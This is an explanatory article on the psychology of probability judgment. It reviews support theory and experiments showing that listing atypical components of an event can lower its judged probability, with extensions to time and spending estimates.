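# When listing unlikely components makes an event seem less probable

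## What does it mean to unpack an event, and what was that expected to do?

In the psychology of judgment, to unpack an event is to describe it by naming some or all of the ways it can happen. Psychologists study unpacking because it changes how probable people judge an event to be, even though the event itself stays the same. The early theory predicted that unpacking would either raise an event's judged probability or leave it unchanged.

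Suppose one person is asked "How likely is it that a European team will win the next football World Cup, rather than a team from elsewhere?" and another is asked "How likely is it that France, Spain, Germany or any other European team will win the next football World Cup, rather than a team from elsewhere?" The first question uses a packed description, which names the event as a whole. The second uses an unpacked description of the same event, which lists some of its components. Components are mutually exclusive ways the event can happen, such as a win by France or a win by Spain, since only one team can win. The phrase "or any other European team" is the catch-all, which covers every component not listed. Without it, the second question would describe a smaller event, because a win for Portugal would no longer count.

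Any result that makes one of these descriptions true also makes the other true. Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, not to descriptions of them. A person whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the theory's rules, must therefore give both descriptions the same probability. This requirement is description invariance, which some authors call extensionality. For example, someone who gives France 15%, Spain 15%, Germany 8% and all the other European teams together 22% must give "a European team" 60%, however the question is worded.

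Two fans can give the same event different probabilities, say 60% and 75%, without violating description invariance. Experimenters therefore give one group the packed description and another the unpacked description, then compare the typical answers. No participant sees both versions, so nobody contradicts herself. But if participants were assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the wording.

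### Support theory

Such gaps do occur. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, trace the evidence back to work of 1978 by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, and note that a more detailed description can raise the judged probability of an event. To account for findings of this kind, Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. They call such a description a hypothesis. A person who judges how likely a hypothesis H is, as opposed to an alternative A, weighs the evidence for each, and the judgment is the share that falls to H:

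P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s(H) is the support for H, or how strong the person perceives the evidence for it to be, and s(A) is the support for A. The formula applies when exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. As Koehler and colleagues explain, support can come from hard data, such as the homicide rate in a population, or from an impression. The support for "Jim is an engineering major" may depend on little more than how much Jim resembles a stereotypical engineering student.

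Support differs from probability in that new evidence can raise it for both H and A at the same time. If both double, the judged probability stays the same, because it depends only on their ratio. Judging H against A and judging A against H use the same two quantities, so the two probabilities add up to 1. But the theory allows two descriptions of the same event to receive different probabilities.

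That comes from a second assumption. Let H₁ to Hₙ be mutually exclusive components that together make up H. Then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

A packed description never has more support than an unpacked description of the same event. Tversky and Koehler expected this for two reasons, one involving memory and the other attention. A list can remind people of components they had forgotten. Someone thinking about European teams may think of France, Spain and Germany but not Croatia, and a list that includes Croatia will remind them of it. A list can also make a component more salient even if people had remembered it. Someone who would have thought of Germany anyway may give it more weight after seeing it listed.

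Both reasons also assume that each additional component a person considers may add evidence for the hypothesis but never takes any away. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai spell out this premise in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. On this view, thoughts about Croatia join the thoughts about France and Spain. If they displaced those thoughts instead, the inequality would no longer follow.

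Koehler and colleagues conclude that people judge a packed description by forming a single summary impression of the whole. If people instead went through the components one by one and added up the evidence, they would already have unpacked the event in their heads, and a list would give them no new information.

To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose that the packed description "a European team" has a support of 30 and the alternative has a support of 20. The judged probability is 30 / (30 + 20), or 0.60. Now suppose that the list reminds people of a team they had forgotten or makes one more vivid, and so raises the support for a European win to 36 while the alternative stays at 20. The judged probability becomes 36 / (36 + 20), or about 0.64. Support has risen by a fifth, but the judgment has risen by only four percentage points because support appears in both the numerator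 and the denominator. The change is even smaller for an event that already seems nearly certain. With 180 against 20, the judged probability starts at 0.90, and raising support by a fifth, to 216, brings it to about 0.92.

Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the hypothesis. If the question mentions "Brazil, Argentina or any other team from outside Europe", and support for that side rises from 20 to 24 while the packed European side stays at 30, the judged chance of a European win falls from 0.60 to about 0.56. Tversky and Koehler report that in experiments, as predicted, judgments rose when they unpacked the hypothesis and fell when they unpacked its alternative.

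The theory does not allow unpacking H itself to lower its judged probability. For the judgment to fall from 0.60 to 0.55 with support for the alternative still at 20, support for a European win would have to drop from 30 to about 24, and the inequality forbids any drop. This is why it mattered that Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found lower judgments when the listed components were atypical.

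### The homicide and trial problems

Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky tested the prediction that unpacking an event raises its judged probability in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). In their homicide problem, some people judged the probability that a death was due to homicide rather than an accident, while others judged the probability that it was due to homicide "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" rather than an accident. The two components are meant to cover every homicide, so the list needs no catch-all. According to Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, people gave the packed description, "homicide" alone, the lower probability.

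The trial problem began with a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged how likely it was that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The other judged how likely the trial was to end in either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury (one that cannot agree). Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai report that the second group's median answer was higher.

Rottenstreich and Tversky explained both results by what comes to mind. This is easy to believe for the trial, because people who hear "not guilty" as the opposite of "guilty" may well overlook the hung jury, which the unpacked description names. It is less obvious for homicide, since almost everyone already knows that killers are either known to their victims or not. They proposed that the two phrases call up particular kinds of killing, such as crimes of passion, which the word "homicide" alone would not have suggested. That may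 be right, but a difference between two sets of probability judgments cannot by itself show which killings people had in mind.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted a higher judgment for the unpacked description three times and observed it twice. They were arguing for a rival account, and three tests are too few to establish much either way. A missing increase does not strictly contradict support theory, because the inequality permits the two supports to be equal, but it does count against the broader expectation that a list will normally raise the judgment. The two successes would fit equally well with a more modest rule, that unpacking raises the judgment when the list supplies something people would otherwise have missed. If they would have thought of everything important anyway, the list may have little effect.

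### Two comparisons that share their names

Researchers call the increase in the homicide and trial problems subadditivity, and they call a decrease superadditivity. They use the same two words for a different comparison, in which people judge each component separately and the experimenter adds up the answers. To distinguish them, researchers call the effect "implicit" in the first comparison and "explicit" in the second.

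| Effect | What the experimenter compares | Subadditivity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | One judgment of the packed description with one judgment of the unpacked description | "Homicide" gets a lower probability than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" | "Homicide" gets a higher probability than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" |
| Explicit | One judgment of the whole with the sum of separate judgments of its components | "Homicide" gets a lower probability than the two separate answers, for an acquaintance and for a stranger, add up to | "Homicide" gets a higher probability than the two separate answers add up to |

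The reversed unpacking effect, in which listing components lowers the judged probability of the event, is implicit superadditivity.

Explicit subadditivity can be very strong. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford University about college students who each had exactly one of four majors (economics, political science, psychology or sociology). The participants learned of one course a student had taken and judged the probability of each major. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but all but 7 participants gave probabilities that totaled more than 1. The researchers also cite similar excesses in the judgments of physicians and options traders.

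Support theory attributes the excess to the support that the alternative loses when it is packed. A person who judges "economics" weighs it against "not economics", a packed description of the other three majors. Suppose, for simplicity, that all four majors have equal support when each stands alone, and that the other three each keep only half of their support inside the phrase "not economics". Then economics gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.40. The same goes for each of the other majors, so the four answers add up to 1.60. If the packed alternative lost no support, each major would get 0.25 and the total would be 1.

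The totals also depended on the evidence, and were higher when the course fitted social science students in general, as statistics did, than when it was French literature or modern physics. Koehler and colleagues suggest that when the evidence for a major is strong, people look less carefully at what "not that major" contains. A course that fits all four majors can then raise all four answers, even though the true probabilities cannot all rise together.

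It would be a mistake, though, to read this as evidence that lists raise judgments. In its fuller form the theory puts three quantities in order. For homicide, with Hₐ for a killing by an acquaintance and Hₛ for a killing by a stranger, the order is

s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ)

The implicit effect is the difference in support between the packed and unpacked descriptions, while the explicit effect is the difference between the packed description and the total for its components judged separately. Support might be 30 for the packed description, 30 for the unpacked description and a total of 45 for the two separate components. The explicit effect would then be large even though the implicit effect was zero. So the Stanford result, though strong, cannot make up for the more limited evidence from the homicide and trial problems.

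### Alternative routes and successive steps

Adding to a description can make the event it describes larger or smaller, and a coherent judge has to respond to those changes. Suppose again that France has a 15% chance of winning the World Cup and Spain another 15%. "France or Spain will win" has a probability of 30%. This is a disjunction, which is true if any of its parts is true, so adding an alternative cannot lower its coherent probability. "France will win, and will win the final on penalties" is a conjunction, which is true only if all its parts are true, so adding a requirement cannot raise its coherent probability. If one in five French victories would come on penalties, the probability of this conjunction is 3%.

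No event can be more probable than another event that includes it, as Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) explain in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*. Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone violates this principle and is called the conjunction fallacy. Their study concerned a disjunction fallacy, which violates the same principle. Participants read brief descriptions of people and ranked seven categories, including nested pairs such as Brazil and South America. Ranking Brazil as more probable than South America is an error, since everyone in Brazil is also in South America.

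Unpacking here means listing alternative ways an event could happen without changing the event itself. If the list is complete or includes a catch-all, a coherent judge should assign the event the same probability as before. Listing alternatives is therefore no reason to lower that probability. The familiar warning that every added detail makes a story less likely applies to successive steps that must all happen.

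The two kinds of addition are easy to confuse because both can appear in one sentence. A component may be a causal pathway with its own steps. For example, "death from pneumonia or any other disease" might become "death from pneumonia that began as influenza, or any other disease". The extra step makes the first pathway less probable because it excludes pneumonia that began in some other way. Those deaths are still deaths from disease, so they move into the catch-all, "any other disease". If pneumonia accounts for 4% of deaths, and a quarter of those cases began as influenza, the named pathway shrinks from 4% to 1%, the catch-all grows by three percentage points, and the total probability of death from disease does not change.

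## Which experiments found that atypical components lower the judgment?

In 1999 Constantinos Hadjichristidis and four co-authors reported a reversed unpacking effect in a conference paper, *Opening Pandora's Box*. The students in their study gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, since the second ends with a catch-all, but naming asthma and the flu made the event seem less likely.

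Unlike the lists in the homicide and trial problems, this one left out the most important components. It named asthma and the flu, which are familiar but minor causes of death, and left major ones, such as heart disease and cancer, in the catch-all. Hadjichristidis and colleagues, who recount the study in a 2001 paper, describe it as selectively unpacking an event into components with little support. They add that in their follow-up studies, listing atypical components of novel categories consistently lowered the judgment. They never found the increase that support theory had led people to expect, even when they listed typical components.

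Asthma and the flu are both atypical and improbable causes of natural death, so the comparison between the two descriptions of natural death doesn't show whether low typicality or low support lowered the judgment. It also doesn't show whether people have to read "asthma" as part of the event they are judging, or whether any reminder of asthma would have the same effect. The 2001 experiment examined this second question.

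### Listing a component or only bringing it to mind

Hadjichristidis and colleagues recruited 162 first-year students, 76 at the University of Durham in England and 86 at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. Each student completed a booklet of eight items, all from one of five conditions. One item introduced Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. The student then judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. The table uses this item to illustrate the five conditions, but the means cover all the items that the researchers analyzed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

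| Condition | What the student did | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | Judged how likely it is that Sarah hates "some types of pets" | 56.2 |
| Typical component listed | Judged how likely it is that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets" | 57.3 |
| Atypical component listed | Judged how likely it is that she hates "horses or some other types of pets" | 44.6 |
| Typical component primed | Studied a list of words that included "tarantulas", then judged the packed description | 55.1 |
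| Atypical component primed | Studied a list of words that included "horses", then judged the packed description | 55.0 |

The tarantula is the typical component, even though few people keep one, because the event is that Sarah hates some pet. A tarantula is a good example of a pet that a child might hate, and a horse is a poor one. To check their choices, the researchers asked the students to rate the typicality of the components after they had made their probability judgments. The components chosen as typical averaged 65.7 in Greensboro and 61.4 in Durham, and those chosen as atypical averaged 34.3 and 30.0. The ratings for one of the eight items went in the opposite direction, so the researchers dropped it and analyzed the other seven.

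Listing an atypical component lowered the mean judgment by 11.6 points, while listing a typical one made almost no difference. The pattern appeared in both countries. Every question also stated the alternative, in this case "loving all pets", to make clear that listing components did not change the event. For instance, if Sarah hates snakes, she does not love all pets, so the description is true whether or not it mentions horses.

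The two priming conditions tested the role of memory. Students in these groups spent a minute studying a list of words, expecting a memory test later, and then judged the packed description. If an atypical component lowers the judgment simply because it is fresh in people's minds, students who had just studied the word "horses" should also have given lower answers than the packed group. If the component matters only when it is part of what people are judging, they should have answered much as the packed group did. Their mean was 55.0, close to the packed group's 56.2.

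This suggests that having an atypical component available in memory is not enough to lower the judgment. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a person considers the component, because a student could study the word "horses" without connecting it with Sarah, and the researchers report no measure of what the students were thinking about as they judged. A reminder more obviously linked to the question might have had an effect.

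The lack of an increase in the other priming group is also less of a problem for support theory than it might appear. Anyone who wonders which pets a child might hate will probably think of spiders anyway, so the reminder added little.

It is less certain how far the main result extends beyond these items. The researchers were looking for an interaction, meaning that typicality should matter more when the component appears in the question than when students have only studied it beforehand. They analyzed the data by participants, to test whether other students would respond to the same items in the same way, and by items, to test whether the result would hold for other items of the same kind. The interaction was clear by participants (p < .005) but weak by items (p < .14). If there were no real interaction, chance alone would produce one as large as the by-items result in roughly one set of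 items out of seven.

The simpler comparison, between the packed description and the one that listed an atypical component, gave a clearer result. The drop was significant both by participants (p < .005) and by items (p < .05), though with only seven items, each one can strongly affect the outcome. The t statistic, which compares an average difference with how much that difference varies, was 2.51 for the drop in the analysis by items. It was 2.43 for the rise with typical components, just short of significance, although the rise was only about a tenth as large. These results are good evidence that an atypical component lowers the judgment, but weaker evidence that a typical one leaves it unchanged.

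### When an atypical component raises the judgment

The pet item cannot separate the effects of typicality and support. A horse is an atypical member of the category "pets that Sarah hates" because there is so little reason to think she hates horses. To separate the two effects, researchers need components that are poor examples of the category but for which people see strong evidence.

In 2004, Sloman and colleagues varied how typical the listed components were and found that typical components made no difference, while atypical ones lowered the judgment. One question asked for the probability that a businessman does business with a European country. The unpacked description was "England, France, or some other European country", which names two countries that most people would have thought of anyway. In another question, as Hadjichristidis and colleagues report, people gave "pneumonia, diabetes,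 cirrhosis, or any other disease" a systematically lower probability as a cause of death than they gave "a disease". The 2001 result might have depended on the students knowing next to nothing about the invented characters. That explanation fits the disease question less well, because it concerns a real population and people have some idea of what others die of.

Sloman and colleagues predicted that listing typical components would leave the judgment unchanged, because people would have thought of them anyway. Atypical components may replace the ones people would otherwise have considered, so the judgment should fall if the new components have less support than those they replace, and rise if they have more. This explanation is the narrow interpretation, and whether it is correct is a separate question from whether the predictions hold. An invented question about how likely an office worker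 is to use a tool tomorrow illustrates the predictions.

| Listed components | Unpacked description | Predicted effect on the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | "a hammer, a screwdriver or any other tool" | None |
| Atypical, with little support | "a pitchfork, a lathe or any other tool" | Lower |
| Atypical, with strong support | "scissors, a stapler or any other tool" | Higher |

The word "tool" tends to make people think of hammers and screwdrivers, which few office workers use on an ordinary day. Scissors and staplers are less typical tools but are much more likely to be on a desk, so listing them should make the event seem more probable.

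Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that the 2004 experiments bore out all of these predictions, including the increase. Odd examples therefore don't always lower the judgment. The result also means that "atypical" and "improbable" are not interchangeable. Wild animals very rarely kill people by shark attack, but it is among the first such deaths that people think of. If the 2004 account is right, adding "a shark or any other wild animal" to a question about these deaths should change the answer very little. An improbable component should lower the judgment only when people would not have thought of it and it displaces something with more support.

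Hadjichristidis and Sloman worked on all three sets of experiments, from 1999, 2001 and 2004, so the experiments are not independent. But the 2004 team also included Rottenstreich, who had helped develop support theory, so not everyone on it had an interest in overturning the theory.

Other researchers have since found that listing components can lower the judgment. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found decreases in six studies, especially when people could already bring the listed details to mind easily. Their studies do not replicate the finding that atypical components are the ones that lower the judgment. Another group later obtained lower judgments from improbable lists in experiments about the objects in a scene.

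### Lists of similar components

Typicality and support do not explain all of a list's effects. In the diversity experiments, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar components with lists of more varied ones, matched for typicality and support. One of their 12 questions was about the probability that a randomly chosen person will go on vacation in a European country. The similar list was "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country", and the diverse list was "Portugal, Ireland, Austria, or some other European country".

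In the first experiment, 86 Italian participants gave ratings on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. The mean was 5.93 (about 49%) for similar lists and 6.51 (about 55%) for diverse lists. A third group judged packed descriptions of the same events, and its mean fell between the other two. In a second experiment, with 131 people and no packed group, the means were 5.86 for similar lists and 6.36 for diverse ones.

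The researchers then tried the comparison with a lottery. Tickets ran from 1 to 100, and one person had bought every ticket above 50 and so had an even chance of winning. One group of participants judged the probability that this person would win "with ticket number #70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets". For the other group, the listed tickets were 57, 74 and 89. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first group averaged 3.68 and the second 3.98. Every listed ticket had the same 1% chance, so differences in the probability of the components cannot explain the gap.

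Some of the drop in the earlier experiments could therefore be due to similarity among the listed components, since two or three atypical components may also resemble each other. Similarity cannot fully explain the drop for items like Sarah's, which listed a single component. The diversity experiments also don't establish that lists of similar components reliably lower the judgment below that for the packed description. The first was a pilot study whose planned test compared similar lists with diverse ones, and the lottery experiment had no packed group.

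### Two answers that total less than 1

The experiments described so far concern the implicit effect. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) examined the explicit effect, which depends on the total of separate judgments. That total was more than 1 for the four college majors at Stanford, but Macchi and colleagues found conditions where it was less than 1. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, the effect appeared with only two alternatives, both with little support.

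Suppose two small towns have different populations, and two people know nothing about either town. One person judges how likely it is that the first town is larger, and the other judges how likely it is that the second town is larger. Exactly one of these is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If each person sees little reason to think that the town in question is large and answers 40%, the total is only 80%.

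A shortfall like this conflicts with support theory more fundamentally than the reversed unpacking effect does. Neither town is a packed alternative, so lost support cannot explain the shortfall as it did for the majors. The theory's formula also makes the two answers add up to 1 however weak the evidence is. If both towns have a support of 2, each gets a probability of 0.50, the same as if both had a support of 200. Weak evidence alone therefore cannot produce a total of 0.80. People must be treating the two towns unequally, depending on which one the question mentions.

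Macchi and colleagues attribute the inequality to how people gather evidence and to their tendency to think less about the alternative they aren't asked about. A person who finds little evidence for the first town may give a low probability without noticing that there is just as little for the second. The same tendency could push the total above 1 when the evidence for both is strong, much as Koehler and colleagues suggested for the majors.

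There is more independent evidence for totals below 1 than for the effect of listing atypical components. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* notes that most studies that add up people's judgments of two complementary events have found totals below 1. In one such study, by Gaëlle Villejoubert and David Mandel, the same people judged both events, and the average total was 0.916. The article on intelligence analysts calls a total below 1 "subadditivity", while Macchi and colleagues call it "superadditivity".

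In both these studies and the reversed unpacking effect, people give low judgments when they concentrate on something for which they see little evidence. However, these studies are not replications of that effect, because their participants did not compare a whole with a list. A person whose two answers total 0.90 might be unaffected by whether a description names components.

### Estimates of how long a task will take

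Researchers have also unpacked tasks. People often predict that they will finish a task sooner than they do, which is known as the planning fallacy. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans proposed in 2004 that this happens partly because people do not think through everything a task involves. In one of their studies, some participants listed the people they planned to buy presents for before predicting how long their Christmas shopping would take. Overall, such lists led to longer estimates, much as support theory would suggest.

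In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (2014), Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked whether the result depends on which parts of a task the list contains. Parts of a task differ from components of an event because a person preparing for a date does all of the parts, whereas only one of the listed diseases causes a death. The logic of the experiment is still the same, since naming some parts of a task and adding "everything else" does not change how much there is to do. The researchers treated the time a part seems to need as the counterpart of support.

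In their first study, 152 undergraduates at the University of Trento imagined that they had an unformatted dictionary definition of the word "morphology" open in a word processor. They estimated how many minutes they would need to make it look like a formatted copy on paper. One group received only this packed question, with no components listed. The second group's question said that the work included adding italics and boldface, among other things, and the third group's mentioned special phonetic characters, among other things. Other people had already judged italics and boldface to be quicker and easier to add than special characters.

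The second and third studies used a different task and varied where in the task the listed part came. Participants imagined that it was noon, they had just been jogging, and someone they had recently met would pick them up for a date at 7 p.m. They estimated how long they would need to get ready. The table gives the mean estimates from all three studies.

| Task and kind of part listed | Estimate with one kind of part listed | Estimate for the packed task | Estimate with the other kind listed |
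|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a text, atypical parts | 6.2 minutes (quick part) | 8.5 minutes | 12.7 minutes (slow part) |
| Preparing for a date, atypical parts | 48.8 minutes (late part) | 57.8 minutes | 74.5 minutes (early part) |
| Preparing for a date, typical parts | 58.1 minutes (late part) | 49.3 minutes | 65.2 minutes (early part) |

In the formatting study, listing the quick part lowered the time estimate, just as listing an atypical component with little support lowers a probability judgment. The difference between that group and the packed group was significant after the researchers adjusted for how good the students thought they were with computers, which widened the gap from 2.2 minutes to 3.4. Listing the slow part raised the estimate, but the researchers report no significant difference between that group and the packed group.

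#### Why the place of a part matters

For the date, the early part was taking off the shoes and jogging clothes, and the late part was putting on the clothes and shoes chosen for the evening. Both activities are short and similar, but the 101 participants' estimates differed by about 26 minutes depending on which one they had read about. Participants who mentioned undressing when they later listed their activities allowed a little over four minutes for it on average, so the time it takes cannot explain the difference.

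Hadjichristidis and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people estimate a duration by running through the task in their heads. On their account, the listed part becomes a reference point. Activities that come after it feel as if they are in the future, and people tend to imagine future activities in more detail than past ones. Someone who starts from taking off the jogging clothes has nearly the whole task ahead, while someone who starts from putting on the evening clothes has nearly all of it behind them, so they think about it less and estimate a shorter time.

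The participants' own lists of what they had thought about fit this account fairly well. Those who read about the late part listed an average of 4.6 activities, compared with 3.7 in the packed group and 5.8 in the group that read about the early part. But they allowed only 8.7 minutes per activity, while the packed group allowed 12.9 and the early group 13.6. This differs from the replacement that the 2004 account describes for probabilities, because the shower and the rest of the preparations were still on the list. However, participants wrote these lists after giving their estimates, and may have added activities that had not occurred to them earlier.

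In a follow-up, 67 people at the University of Leeds rated how far they had mentally pictured or thought through what they needed to do. Those who read about the early part averaged 7.3 on an 11-point scale, and those who read about the late part averaged 5.6. The two groups did not differ in how close they felt to the end of the task.

The comparison with the packed group is weaker here than in the formatting study. Pairwise tests found a significant difference only between the early and late groups, so the claim that a late part lowers the estimate below the packed one depends on a trend across the three groups, in the predicted order. The effect can also arise only when the parts follow one another in time. Listed diseases such as pneumonia and cirrhosis have no such order, so this finding does not help explain why listing them lowers a probability.

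#### Typical parts

In the third study, 125 Trento undergraduates estimated the time for the same preparations, but the lists now named typical parts. The early part was taking a shower and the late part was getting dressed. The three groups' estimates did not differ significantly, which the researchers take as support for the view that typical parts do not affect the estimate.

The means make that conclusion seem less secure. Average estimates were longer with both typical lists than with the packed question, by about 9 minutes for getting dressed and 16 for taking a shower. Individual estimates varied so widely that these differences could be due to chance, but that variation also means the study could have missed a real increase. A real increase would fit Kruger and Evans's older finding that listing the parts of a task lengthens the estimate.

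The difference between typical and atypical components is also small in these studies. "Getting dressed" counted as typical and "putting on the clothes and shoes you've selected" as atypical, although they describe nearly the same activity. The researchers based the classification on the steps people mention when they make their own lists. Participants might write "dress up" but would not normally mention putting on the chosen shoes as a separate step. This criterion is reasonable, but it means the two studies differ in how finely the list divides the task as well as in typicality.

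Another difference from the earlier work on planning is that Kruger and Evans had people draw up their own lists, whereas Hadjichristidis and colleagues supplied the parts. People who make their own lists will tend to write down whatever is typical for them, along with things they might otherwise have forgotten, and they have little reason to dwell on one minor step. Hadjichristidis and colleagues leave to future research whether people who had to list quick or late parts themselves would also give shorter estimates. The evidence that atypical parts can shorten an estimate comes from one study of each kind, by a team whose lead author had also worked on the probability experiments.

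### Predictions of spending

The evidence on spending is thinner. In *Spending Predictions* (2016), Hadjichristidis, Pillai and Burman presented work on whether the typicality of a listed item affects how much people expect to spend. The published version, *Effects of Unpacking in Spending Predictions* (2017), is an extended abstract. The researchers compare a packed category, such as "monthly spending on groceries", with an unpacked one that covers the same purchases, such as "monthly spending on meat and other groceries".

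In their later paper on diversity, Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite this work as evidence for the same predictions about typicality and support that Sloman and colleagues had tested with probabilities. If that is right, listing atypical items should lower the prediction when people spend little on them and raise it when they spend a lot. But this brief statement about a conference study by two of the same researchers is much weaker evidence than the formatting experiment, for which the effect size and number of participants are reported.

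*Bigger Not Better* (2014) reports four fuller studies of spending, in which participants predicted their spending for a coming week, a weekend, a vacation or particular events, and later reported what they had spent. Unpacking the details of the expected expenses raised predictions in all four. When people otherwise predicted too little, unpacking removed the error, and when their predictions were otherwise accurate on average, it made them too high. The studies did not compare typical expenses with atypical ones, so they do not contradict the claim about typicality. They do show that unpacking does not usually lower predictions of spending, just as it does not usually lower judgments of probability.

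## Why would an unlikely example pull down the probability of the whole?

Support theory cannot explain these lower judgments, because it adds up the support for the components a person considers, and no component can have negative support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues wanted to keep the theory's central idea, that people judge probabilities by weighing evidence, so in 2001 they suggested three modest changes, any of which would allow a decrease. Listed components might replace others that people would have thought of, some components might have negative support, or people might average the support instead of adding it up.

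To compare these rules, suppose that a packed description brings to mind three typical components, with supports of 12, 10 and 8, and that the alternative has a support of 30. The event's support also totals 30, so its judged probability is 30 / (30 + 30), or 0.50. Now suppose that a list introduces an atypical component with a support of only 2. If people add it to the others, the total becomes 32 and the judged probability rises slightly, to 32 / 62, or 0.52. The original theory predicts this rise, but in the experiments with weak, atypical components, the judged probability fell.

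### Replacing a typical component

On the narrow interpretation, people understand a packed description in terms of its typical members, and an unpacked description mainly in terms of the members it lists. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that support theory already assumed something like the first of these claims. They also connect it with work on surprise and blame by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who had proposed that people judge how surprising an event is by comparing it with alternatives that come to mind easily. The 2001 paper extends this idea to the event being judged.

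The first claim explains why listing typical components has little effect, but not why listing atypical ones lowers the judged probability. If people added an atypical component to the typical ones they already had in mind, total support would still rise. For support to fall, the atypical component must replace a typical one. In their later paper on diversity, Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe the 2004 proposal this way, suggesting that people "perhaps" consider the listed examples in place of the usual ones.

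If the component with a support of 2 replaces the one with 12, the total falls to 20 and the judged probability to 20 / 50, or 0.40. If it replaces the one with 8 instead, the judged probability is 24 / 54, or 0.44. If it replaces all three, the judged probability is 2 / 32, or 0.06. The proposal does not specify which components are replaced, or how many, so it predicts the direction of the change much better than its size.

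There is also little direct evidence about what people have in mind as they judge. The closest comes from an experiment in the diversity paper, where 494 Italian participants made a probability judgment about either a car or an illness, then had 45 seconds to name as many examples as they could. Those who had read a diverse list named about as many examples as those who had read a list of similar ones, but from slightly more categories (2.99 against 2.76). Neither measure accounted for the difference in their probability judgments. The experiment had no packed group, so it could not show whether a list drives out typical examples. But it suggests that a change in what people recall may not be what changes their judgment.

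### Counting a component as evidence against the event

A component with negative support would count against the event. This makes some sense for Sarah, the eight-year-old who might hate some type of pet. Someone who reads about horses may picture her enjoying them and find it easier to believe that she loves all pets. If horses have a support of −5, the total support falls from 30 to 25 and the judged probability falls to 25 / 55, or 0.45.

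The same result is possible without negative support. If thinking about horses instead raises the support for "loving all pets" from 30 to 36, the judgment is 30 / 66, which is also 0.45. A probability judgment alone cannot show which of these happened. Negative support also needs a lower limit, because seven components at −5 would bring the event's total to −5 and its probability to an impossible −0.20.

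This explanation is less convincing for deaths from disease. Cirrhosis may be a minor cause of death, but every death from cirrhosis is a death from disease, so it is hard to see why thinking about cirrhosis would be evidence that a death had some other kind of cause. And if a person gives cirrhosis even a little positive support, this rule raises the judged probability, just as ordinary summing does.

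### Averaging the support

Under averaging, a weak component can lower the judgment even if it is evidence for the event and displaces no other component. The three typical components have an average support of 10. If the alternative also averages 10, the judgment for the packed event is again 0.50. Adding a component with a support of 2 lowers the event's average to 32 / 4 = 8 and the judgment to 8 / 18 = 0.44. Replacement gave the same figure when the weak component displaced the one with a support of 8, so one experiment with one atypical component might not distinguish the two rules.

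None of these rules lowers the judged probability of the whole just because a component is atypical. The table also includes a case in which the atypical component has more support (15) than any typical one.

| Rule | Judgment with a component of support 2 | Judgment with a component of support 15 | When a component lowers the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | 0.52 | 0.60 | Never |
| Summing, with negative support allowed | 0.52 | 0.60 | When its support is below zero |
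| Replacement | 0.40 (replacing the 12) | 0.55 (replacing the 8) | When it has less support than the component it replaces |
| Averaging | 0.44 | 0.53 | When its support is below the average of the others |

All of these rules allow the increase that Sloman and colleagues found for atypical components with strong support, so that result does not help us choose between replacement and averaging.

If people average the support for an event's components, adding a second component with the same support as the first should not make the event seem any more probable. The person in the lottery experiment who had bought 50 of the 100 tickets had the same chance with each one, so averaging would give all 50 together no more support than a single ticket. Nobody who understands a lottery reasons like that, so averaging cannot be how people judge every kind of event.

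### Averaging by similarity and adding by frequency

Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that the rule depends on the kind of evidence people use. In the trial problem, someone might estimate how often trials end in "not guilty" and how often in a hung jury, then add the two frequencies. For questions about pets or restaurants, people may instead judge how well each example fits the description they read. Adding frequencies is natural because the combined frequency of two outcomes is higher than that of either alone. Adding degrees of resemblance is less natural, so people may form an overall impression closer to an average.

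*Similarity between hypotheses and evidence* (Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, 1999) provides the main evidence for this. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken, socially conscious and single woman. They gave more support to "Linda is a journalist" than to "Linda is a journalist or a realtor" (an estate agent). Linda sounds like a journalist and not much like a realtor. If her resemblance to a journalist is worth 12 and her resemblance to a realtor is worth 4, averaging them gives 8, which is lower than the 12 for journalist alone, while adding them would give 16.

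This is a disjunction fallacy and not an unpacking effect, because the longer description covers a larger event. The result is useful for comparing the rules because replacement cannot easily explain it. The longer description names both occupations, so "realtor" could replace "journalist" in people's minds only if they ignored an option printed in the question.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues also report that the effect disappeared when the question was about a class of people instead of one person. Participants did not judge a randomly selected American less likely to be "a journalist or a realtor" than to be "a journalist". With no description to match, people presumably have to think about how common the two occupations are. The suggestion predicts this contrast, although how people reached their answers is inferred from the answers themselves and was not measured.

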